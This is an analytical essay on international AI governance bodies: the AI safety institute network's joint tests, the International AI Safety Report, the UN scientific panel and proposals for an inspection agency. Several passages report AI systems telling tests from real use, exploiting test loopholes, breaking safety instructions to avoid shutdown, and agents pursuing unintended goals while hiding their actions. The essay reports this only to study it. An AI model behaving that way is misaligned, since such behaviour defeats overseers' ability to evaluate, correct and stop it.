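Gina Raimondo launched the plan for a network at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Italy and Germany were potential members at the time, but neither was among the ten that met in San Francisco that November. Those ten were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026.

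The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations". The U.S. Department of Commerce's launch announcement named the US institute as the first chair and left the details of governance for later discussion. It mentions no treaty, joint staff or common budget. It lists separate promises by three governments and several philanthropies, totalling more than $11 million, for research on AI-generated content, such as fake images and voices that criminals use for fraud. South Korea, for example, promised $1.8 million a year for four years to its own programme.

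The UK institute has coordinated the network since December 2025. It leads the drafting of shared guidance, but there is no sign that it can give the other members instructions.

### One model, three sets of scores

The network ran its first joint test in October and November 2024, before its first meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. They wanted to find out whether they would get the same results, so it did not matter much that the benchmarks were very easy for current models and probably could no longer separate good ones from very good ones.

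The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a test of school maths problems in which all three teams showed the model eight worked examples before each question. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but their results did not match at first. The American team reported a score of 96.4%, while Singapore's first result was 89.9%.

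The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the text, and to how much text it let the model write. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the software cuts it off before it states the answer. After the teams aligned these details, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and Britain's was 94.8%.

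On a reading test, the teams deliberately wrote their instructions differently. Some questions had no answer in the passage, which tested whether the model would invent one.

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic, four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The scores differ by more than nine points. If the British and American institutes had tested different models, a minister could easily have mistaken this gap for a difference between the models.

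### Safeguards in ten languages

In February 2025 the network published a larger exercise on whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Its members translated over 6,000 prompts, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Australia repeated the tests in Mandarin, and Japan did so in Japanese.

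Another AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, and speakers of each language checked its verdicts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The share was usually slightly lower in other languages than in English. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models responded acceptably only about half the time. On privacy, however, English was behind the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

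The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, it had accepted a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, the user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test.

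The reviewers also noticed problems that a translator might miss. Canada's team, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test copyright safeguards in Canada, where the poem has been out of copyright since 2016. Observations like these are good reasons to involve many countries. However, most languages had few reviewers, and the reported results come from a single run.

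Britain led a smaller set of hacking tests on Mistral Large, using the public benchmark Cybench and another from France. This time the members agreed on their prompts beforehand. That saved time the November teams had spent reconciling their results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

### Agents, fraud and hacking

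In July 2025 the network tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. All nine members other than the United States took part. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something plainly criminal. In others the request was innocent, but the task included an attempt to hijack the agent, such as a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

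Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found that the larger of two models passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. Not every failure was dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, in some tasks, could not work the tools, and such breakdowns were common. Two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers even more than in the language exercise, usually because the judges were too lenient. Disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% depending on the judge and the language. Some agents said they were in a simulation, which raises doubts about how they would behave outside one.

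Britain led the hacking tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office on two open models. They changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the score, and the choice of benchmark mattered most. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, although instructions had mattered a good deal in the 2024 reading test. More randomness in the model's output lowered one model's score but not the other's.

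Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, hardly helped either. That finding may be out of date, since the UK institute warned a year later that low token limits can make newer models seem less capable than they are.

None of the reports on the three exercises mentions access to an unreleased model. Meta, Mistral and Google had already released their models, and the hacking tests of 2025 used open models. The only uncertain case is the larger model in the fraud tests, a closed-weight model that Seah and colleagues do not name.

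### Who ran the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in all three exercises, based on the exercise reports. The table gives its totals.

| Member | Exercises led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
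| European Union | 0 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

Kenya reviewed responses in Kiswahili for the language exercise, and for the later agent exercise it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in this way does not give a country the means to decide what counts as a danger and test for it. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise.

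The agent exercise supports their criticism, because its AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers could see these errors but had no control over the scoring system. Canada has no recorded model runs either, so lack of money does not fully explain the division of work. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports do not show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles, and that a report may omit some of a member's work. For a small institute, reviewing responses in its own language may be a better use of staff than running the same model a second time.

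The network published three exercises in nine months, but Adan and colleagues found no more by October 2026. The network seems to have shifted its effort to guidance.

### A name without "safety"

The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained that priorities had evolved and that measurement science had to keep pace with the technology. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* similarly described a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable methods.

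Others saw a political pattern. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described the network as the latest of several bodies to drop the word. A few weeks before the San Diego meeting, Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) had argued that Britain was moving away from AI safety to align itself with American priorities. It cited the UK institute's renaming and both countries' refusal to sign a declaration at that year's Paris summit.

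The official explanation is accurate but incomplete. All three exercises had been mainly about how to measure, but the network has also narrowed its subject. At its launch it published a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI and a research agenda on AI-generated content, whereas its 2026 joint documents are about how to run and report tests.

The new name may also have helped to keep the United States involved. The US institute missed the agent exercise in July but hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST now describes the institute's purpose in the network in national terms, saying that it wants technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

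### Points of agreement and open questions

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide beforehand what a test is for, choose settings that suit that purpose, and describe their methods so that others can repeat the test. They should check results for faults, report each test separately, say how uncertain the results are, and put the main findings in language policymakers can follow. They should also consider other languages and cultures.

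Few researchers would object to these points, which are too general to settle a disagreement between two institutes. But several of the points address problems that the exercises had exposed. For example, the teams in the 2024 pilot could find out why their maths scores differed only because they had recorded their settings.

The members left five questions open. They had not agreed whether each test needs a "risk model", an explanation of how what it measures could lead to harm. They also had not settled what evaluators should do first when money is short, how much they should publish, how flexible a standard report form should be, or how to test a complete AI system, with its filters and tools, as opposed to the model inside it.

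By July, three members had written papers on these questions. Singapore's paper covered testing complete systems. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help someone misuse a model or spoil a test. According to AISI, the French paper advised evaluators to start by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision.

### The 2026 guidance on automated evaluation

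In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed much more specific guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is meant for outside evaluators, including private firms, who use existing tests that software can score. For example, it suggests setting aside 20% to 30% of the questions for the final result and using most of the rest to adjust the prompts. A score on the same questions used to adjust the prompts tends to exaggerate how good the model is.

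Evaluators should also compare an AI judge's verdicts with people's, and check whether models cheat. They should be suspicious of large differences between their own scores and the developer's, because the company hosting a model may be running a degraded copy of it.

The guidance leaves out tests of safeguards and includes little advice specific to agents, although the network had run exercises on both. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so a government cannot use it to judge which scores are concerning. The members intend to work on agents next.

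### How repeated runs change a score

The members recommend running each test question several times because a model's results vary. In the 2025 hacking tests, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 39 of a benchmark's 79 tasks, and the other model did so for 45.

In an imaginary test of 100 tasks, the model always solves 25, never solves another 25, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 50. Its expected score is 50%, but luck on the uncertain tasks can easily change the score in a single run. Each uncertain task contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 12.5. About 95% of results therefore fall within 1.96 × √12.5, or 6.9 percentage points, of the expected score. Averaging several runs divides the variance by the number of runs.

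That margin applies only to these 100 tasks. An evaluator usually wants to know how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, and a different 100 might include more easy ones. In this example, the choice of tasks adds another 12.5 to the variance, and repeating the same tasks does not reduce that amount.

| Runs of each task | Margin for these 100 tasks | Margin for tasks of this kind |
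|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.9 points | ±9.8 points |
| 5 | ±3.1 points | ±7.6 points |
| 10 | ±2.2 points | ±7.3 points |
| 20 | ±1.5 points | ±7.1 points |

Going from one run to five is clearly worthwhile, but going from five to ten changes the last column little. In hacking tests by Seah and colleagues, uncertainty likewise fell over the first five runs and then levelled off. An evaluator who can make 400 attempts would do better to run 400 different tasks once each, for a margin of ±4.9 points, than 100 tasks four times each, for ±7.7. The guidance therefore advises evaluators to consider the number of questions as well as the number of runs. However, good new tasks are expensive to write, while repeating old ones takes only computing time.

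### What the network cannot do

The network cannot make a company hand over a model. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* describes the institutes as lacking regulatory authority, except for the EU's AI Office. Any powers the Office has come from EU law, and it does not use them on behalf of other network members such as Kenya or Japan.

The network is also poorly suited to sharing confidential findings. It has no published arrangement for handling them, and its members still disagree about how much evaluators should disclose. Only four of the ten members belong to the Five Eyes alliance and can use its secure channels, so the most dangerous findings would probably reach just a few close allies.

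Most countries are not members of the network. It tested models in Hindi, Telugu and Mandarin without an Indian or Chinese institute taking part. Its documents may influence evaluators in non-member countries, but the Indian and Brazilian governments have not agreed to them.

China's absence is the most serious gap because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which people in every member country can download. The members can test these models without China's help, but they cannot ask a Chinese institute what it has found or agree with it on how to measure a dangerous capability. An invitation is unlikely because American policy is to take part in the network to "counter authoritarian influence." China would also have little reason to accept.

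### The case for a modest forum

A formal organisation might have fixed some of these problems, but it would have taken much longer to set up. The network met six months after the Seoul summit with its first joint test already finished.

The network has also survived changes that could have destroyed a more ambitious body. A week after its first meeting, Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether doubts about the future of the US institute would hamper cooperation. The new American administration changed the institute's name and purpose, and it opposes new international oversight of AI. Yet the United States stayed in the network, presumably because membership requires little and commits it to nothing. A treaty body with power over American companies would have given the administration a strong reason to leave.

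The network's small size and technical agenda also help it. Ten teams of engineers can compare code and find that a piece of software is misreading answers, which a conference of 190 governments could not do. The IPCC's members, for example, have spent years arguing over a timetable. Using public models also lets outsiders repeat the tests.

This is a good case for leaving measurement methods to an informal group. The case is weaker for anything that costs members money or requires them to give something up. The network has no common budget, so its pace depends on what a few institutes are willing to do, and Singapore and Britain have done most of the work so far. If either lost interest, no rule would oblige another member to take over. A small secretariat and a shared fund for computing would make the network less dependent on these two countries and let Kenya run its own tests, without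 giving anyone power over companies or governments.

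## The two international scientific assessments that were created

The network's guidance helps evaluators run individual tests. Two international panels now assess what hundreds of tests and studies mean together, and report to governments. The first writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a single report that governments requested at the 2023 summit. The second is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second.

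### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

The first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, and the second on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India later that month. The British government commissioned the second report, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank. Staff of the UK institute and of Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded in Montreal, run the secretariat. The Crown owns the copyright, and the credits list no other government as a funder.

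Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they wrote the second edition:

1. A team of more than 30 people drafted the chapters under Bengio, two lead writers and several chapter leads.
2. Outside specialists commented on the early drafts.
3. The team combined the chapters and sent them to an advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations.
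4. The writers decided which comments to accept.

The report differs most from those of the IPCC in the last step. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. For this report, twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an expert to an advisory panel, whose members could point out mistakes but not veto a sentence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on the same terms. These companies have an obvious interest in how the report describes their products, but they also know more about those products than anyone else. Bengio has final responsibility for the text.

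A government that "backs" the report has therefore nominated an expert but has not endorsed the findings. The 29 countries are all those that attended the 2023 summit except the United States, including China and India, plus Mexico and New Zealand. The US government had supported the first edition. Bengio said it commented on drafts of the second but declined to put its name to the final version. The practical loss is small because no American official had to approve the text. Still, the government with the most power over the leading developers now has an easy excuse to ignore the report.

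The writers decided early on that one report a year was not enough. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer in October 2025, explained that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". Two shorter updates came out before the second edition. The Australian government, one of the backers, posted the first update on its website as *First key update* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

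### Findings of the 2026 edition

The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues left these subjects out of the second edition, partly because the UN panel would cover them, and focused on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that capabilities were growing quickly but unevenly. The best systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Evidence of some harms had become much firmer. Criminals and groups linked to states were using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological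 weapon. The evidence on jobs was weaker. Overall employment had not changed, but demand seemed to be falling for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing.

The most important finding for the national institutes was that pre-deployment testing had become harder. Models more often distinguished tests from real use and found loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. Test results also did not reliably predict what happened in real use.

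Bengio and colleagues made no specific policy recommendations but described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may choose measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may act too late. The dilemma is much less severe for measures that are easy to reverse. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, would do little harm if it proved unnecessary and would produce some of the missing evidence.

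### How states created the UN panel

A UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel in September 2024, and member states accepted the idea that month in the Global Digital Compact, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) contains these rules:

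- The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.
- The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.
- They write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when they see a need.
- They may not deal with military uses of AI.
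- Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The resolution does not require the UN to publish what they disclose.

Secretary-General António Guterres issued an open call and then recommended a single list of 40 names. More than 2,600 people had applied, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote.

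The United States had let the founding resolution pass less than six months earlier, but this time it insisted on a recorded vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Its representative also warned the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, although the panel can only publish reports. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, whom its representative linked to a state-owned bank.

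The British representative urged the new members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. This was sensible, since the resolution leaves all three open. China's representative wanted the panel to treat helping countries with little AI expertise, known as capacity-building, as a core issue.

The members chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Some have ties to the industry, such as Jian Wang, who founded the cloud-computing business of the Chinese company Alibaba.

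The Assembly told Guterres to staff the panel from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy, contributed money or in-kind support. The secretariat acknowledged that the panel could not have done its work without these contributions. The panel therefore depends on a few donors, as the IPCC does.

### The preliminary report of 1 July 2026

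The panel first met in March 2026. Its members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and Ressa said they wrote the report in about a month and a half. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail.

According to a United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Forty scientists had to agree, so the most disputed claims needed the most evidence. This protects well against exaggeration, but it also means a government cannot tell from the report whether the typical member is slightly or much more worried than the text suggests.

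The panel's central finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Nobody can guarantee that an AI agent will obey its instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

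Much of the report is about who controls AI and whom it serves. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. Current models work well in only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, a machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel suggested that national and regional safety institutes might help more countries assess AI for themselves.

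The members also said they did not know whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks would add up to growth across a whole economy, or what the overall effect on jobs would be. They could not say how much AI had raised the risk of someone outside a government deliberately causing a pandemic. They catalogued more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from laws to company pledges, but found little evidence about which ones work.

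A week after the report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that it did not establish the panel's independence. The members have formally promised not to take instructions from any government or other outside source. That is a reasonable start, but publishing their conflict-of-interest statements and their rules for settling disagreements would be more convincing.

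The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since issued briefs on single subjects. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), the first, dated 21 September, covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which took place between May and July. The panel found that three conditions had combined: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Beyond the security lapses, the panel worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing.

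A second brief followed on 20 November. Its main point, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, is that a country can benefit from AI without building frontier models. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The same resolution created a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its evidence and governments discuss how to respond. The first took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and the second will be in New York in May 2027.

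The co-chairs hold strictly to this division of labour. At the launch, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why they had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not their role and would politicise the panel's work. Ressa said that staying out of policy made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of the Geneva meeting had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States took part at working level, although it had voted against the panel. In a later discussion among policy experts, several were fairly positive about the meeting, but others found it abstract and could not see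 what it would lead to.

The Dialogue cannot make rules, and the co-chairs of each meeting only write a summary. In 2027 they will also consult governments to find "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, states may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue on their present terms. The panel therefore has little more than a year to persuade governments that it is useful, although no single country can veto its renewal.

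### The two assessments compared

| Point of comparison | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Britain chose the chair; 29 countries and three organisations nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Control of the text | Bengio and the writing team | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| Scope | Risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
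| Cycle | Two annual editions so far, with two updates in 2025 | One report a year, plus thematic briefs |
| Money | Commissioned by Britain; secretariat shared with Mila | UN staff and voluntary contributions |
| Unpublished evidence | No right to see it; companies comment on drafts | No right to see it |

Neither body can require a company to show it an unreleased model or a confidential test result. The writers of the International AI Safety Report relied on published evidence. The UK institute helps to run the report and has tested many models before release, but the writers' account of their process doesn't describe any access to the institute's private findings. A company reviewing a draft can correct a mistake about its model without disclosing anything more damaging.

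Both assessments copied the IPCC's basic method of reviewing existing research and leaving policy to governments. They also let governments help choose the experts but, unlike the IPCC, do not require governments to approve the text. Like the IPCC, the UN panel was created by a decision of states. The International AI Safety Report has no such basis and depends on the British government continuing to commission it.

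Both assessments are also much smaller than the IPCC's. The UN panel's forty members wrote its preliminary report themselves, with help from UN staff, and left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards. Neither assessment describes a public record of reviewers' comments like the IPCC's, so it is harder for outsiders to see what changes companies or government nominees requested.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, describes the balance between scientific independence and political legitimacy as a "fragile equilibrium" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Both AI assessments lean towards independence, which makes them faster to produce and plainer in language but leaves governments less committed to them. This weaker commitment probably makes little difference to the United States,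 which would hardly have joined a negotiated process anyway. It may matter more for countries such as Brazil and India, whose delegates might have defended a text they had helped to negotiate.

### An example of delay

Ressa said the figures in the UN panel's preliminary report ran through May 2026. The panel published the report on 1 July, and a lot happened in June.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
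| End of May | The report's figures end |
| 12 June | Anthropic takes its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline |
| 16 June | The Chinese model GLM-5.2 comes out |
| 26 June | OpenAI begins a limited release of GPT-5.6 |
| 1 July | The panel publishes its report, and Anthropic restores its two models |

Four leading models were therefore too new for the report to assess properly. The International AI Safety Report took longer to appear, and its evidence stops before December 2025, about two months before publication.

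The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become 10% to 19% longer in the month between the report's evidence cutoff and its publication. By the New York meeting in May 2027, about a year after the cutoff, they would be roughly three to eight times as long. The wait for the next report therefore matters far more than the time spent writing this one. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released six more models.

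Short updates are better than cutting another two weeks from the drafting, which would gain very little and leave less time to check the text. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident appeared within about three months of the intrusion, which is fast for a committee of 40. Some findings also stay accurate much longer than benchmark scores. For example, the release of GPT-5.6 did not change the concentration of computing power in two countries.

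### Duplication or a useful check

Governments have more reason to believe a conclusion if two separate groups reach it from the same evidence. The two AI assessments agree on a good deal. Tanner and colleagues describe a discussion in which participants noticed that both assessments cover disruption to jobs, biological risks and threats to people's autonomy, and that both find gaps in the methods for measuring and reducing risk before release.

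This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two groups overlap. Bengio leads both. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel also cites that report for some of its main claims, including the evidence dilemma. If Bengio and his colleagues have misjudged something important, the same mistake could easily appear in both assessments.

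Two assessments can also confuse governments. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. In September the UN panel said that the conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system. These statements are compatible because Bengio and colleagues meant a situation with no clear way to regain control, while the panel meant one in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. An official who read only the headlines would think that the scientists had changed their minds, or that the world had become far more dangerous in seven months.

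There are still good reasons to keep both. The UN panel covers languages, children's rights and development, which matter a great deal to countries without frontier companies. The International AI Safety Report can examine the frontier in more depth and does not need agreement among 40 people from 37 countries. If the General Assembly ended the panel, or a British government lost interest in the report, the other could continue. The narrower scope of the report's 2026 edition shows that the two groups have already started to divide the work.

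A stricter division between the two assessments would help more. The easiest improvement would be for each group to explain where and why it disagrees with the other, using the same definitions. Different leaders would also make the groups more independent, although few scientists have Bengio's standing with so many governments.

### Effects on government decisions

There is no clear evidence that either assessment has changed a government decision. British and Indian ministers wrote warm forewords to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, but these don't show that it changed policy. The UN panel gave the Geneva meeting a common starting point, but the meeting produced no binding commitments. Leaders of 20 countries called for control of frontier AI on the same day that the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident, so the brief is very unlikely to have prompted their call.

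National institutes seem to have more direct influence. Burnham, for example, read to MPs from the UK institute's letter when he set out his principles for AI. An institute can brief its own ministers on a particular problem just before they make a decision, and can include information it could never publish. A yearly review of the whole field is published on a fixed schedule and has to suit every reader.

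It may be too early to judge. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments used it in negotiating the climate convention they signed two years later. The AI assessments have no treaty negotiation to inform. The closest equivalent is the search for "common understandings" around the New York meeting in 2027, where governments will have to decide which of the panel's findings they are willing to endorse.

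## Proposals for an international body that checks compliance

A scientific panel can report that a company's safeguards are weak, but nobody has to act on the report. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. This international authority would have the power to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, test whether it met safety standards and restrict its use. In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but added that only member states could create one.

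The UN's advisory body on AI said in 2024 that states might need an agency with enforcement powers if the risks grew. After AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests in the summer of 2026, several governments and companies revived the idea, but their proposals have little in common.

### What the IAEA can do

An oversight body needs a standard to check against, a right of access, a way to verify what it is told, and consequences for anyone who refuses to cooperate. A research body can work without any of these, as the national institutes mostly do.

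The IAEA's main standard comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to turn nuclear material into weapons. Each of these countries signs an agreement that lets the agency's inspectors into its declared nuclear sites. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside the sites they visited, so the agency drew up an additional agreement in 1997. Countries that accept it must also let inspectors into other places, often at 24 hours' notice.

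Nuclear verification is largely bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 35 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104.5 kg, the missing half kilogram may be a measurement error. If they measure 97 kg, the gap is 8 kg, which the agency assumes is enough to make a bomb. Inspectors also use seals, cameras and dust samples to check that the records haven't been falsified.

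Enforcement is the weakest part of the International Atomic Energy Agency's system, as North Korea showed. In 1992, inspectors' samples suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it declared. The inspectors asked to see two more sites, and North Korea refused. The agency's board reported this to the UN Security Council in 1993, which is about the most it can do when a country refuses. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

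### Why a model is harder to inspect than plutonium

The IAEA can detect the removal of plutonium from a plant by comparing the plant's inventory with its records. The same check would not detect an employee copying a model's weights onto a drive, because the company would still have the original. The copy could then run in any suitable data centre without leaving particles for inspectors to sample.

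A standard for AI is also harder to write than one for nuclear material. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, but a model's measured abilities vary with the test and may improve after release when somebody builds better software around it. A threshold based on computing power is easier to check, but it goes out of date as developers learn to produce the same abilities with less computing power.

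Chips are the closest thing AI has to nuclear material because they are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and a large data centre full of them uses too much electricity to hide easily. Altman and his colleagues suggested in 2023 that tracking computing power and energy use could help a good deal. But counting chips only shows how much computing a company could do. The same machines can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors would still need to see some of what ran on them.

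The IAEA and an AI agency would differ most in whom they inspect. The IAEA mainly checks countries that do not have nuclear weapons. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency would mainly have to inspect the United States and China, since their companies make nearly all the most advanced models. Both countries can also veto any Security Council resolution against them, so they could block enforcement by an AI agency that relied on the Council, as the IAEA does.

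### The September 2026 call for control

The leaders' joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, came out on 21 September 2026, and the Dutch government published it the next day. The text on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland contains three requests:

- Companies should have transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
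- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

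The first request is odd because only a law can make a company's testing mandatory in any useful sense. The signatories did not promise to pass one, although several of them lead governments that could. The proposed institution would have a standard and perhaps a means of verification, but the text specifies no consequence for noncompliance other than a meeting.

News reports disagree about how many countries signed the statement. The list of signatories has 22 names, but Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. That leaves 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Finnish announcement, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti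 Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. Stanciuc's figure of 21 may count Finland twice, or may include a country that joined a day later, since the statement is open to new signatories.

None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed, and neither did Japan or India. Five of the ten members of the network of national institutes signed: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the European Commission.

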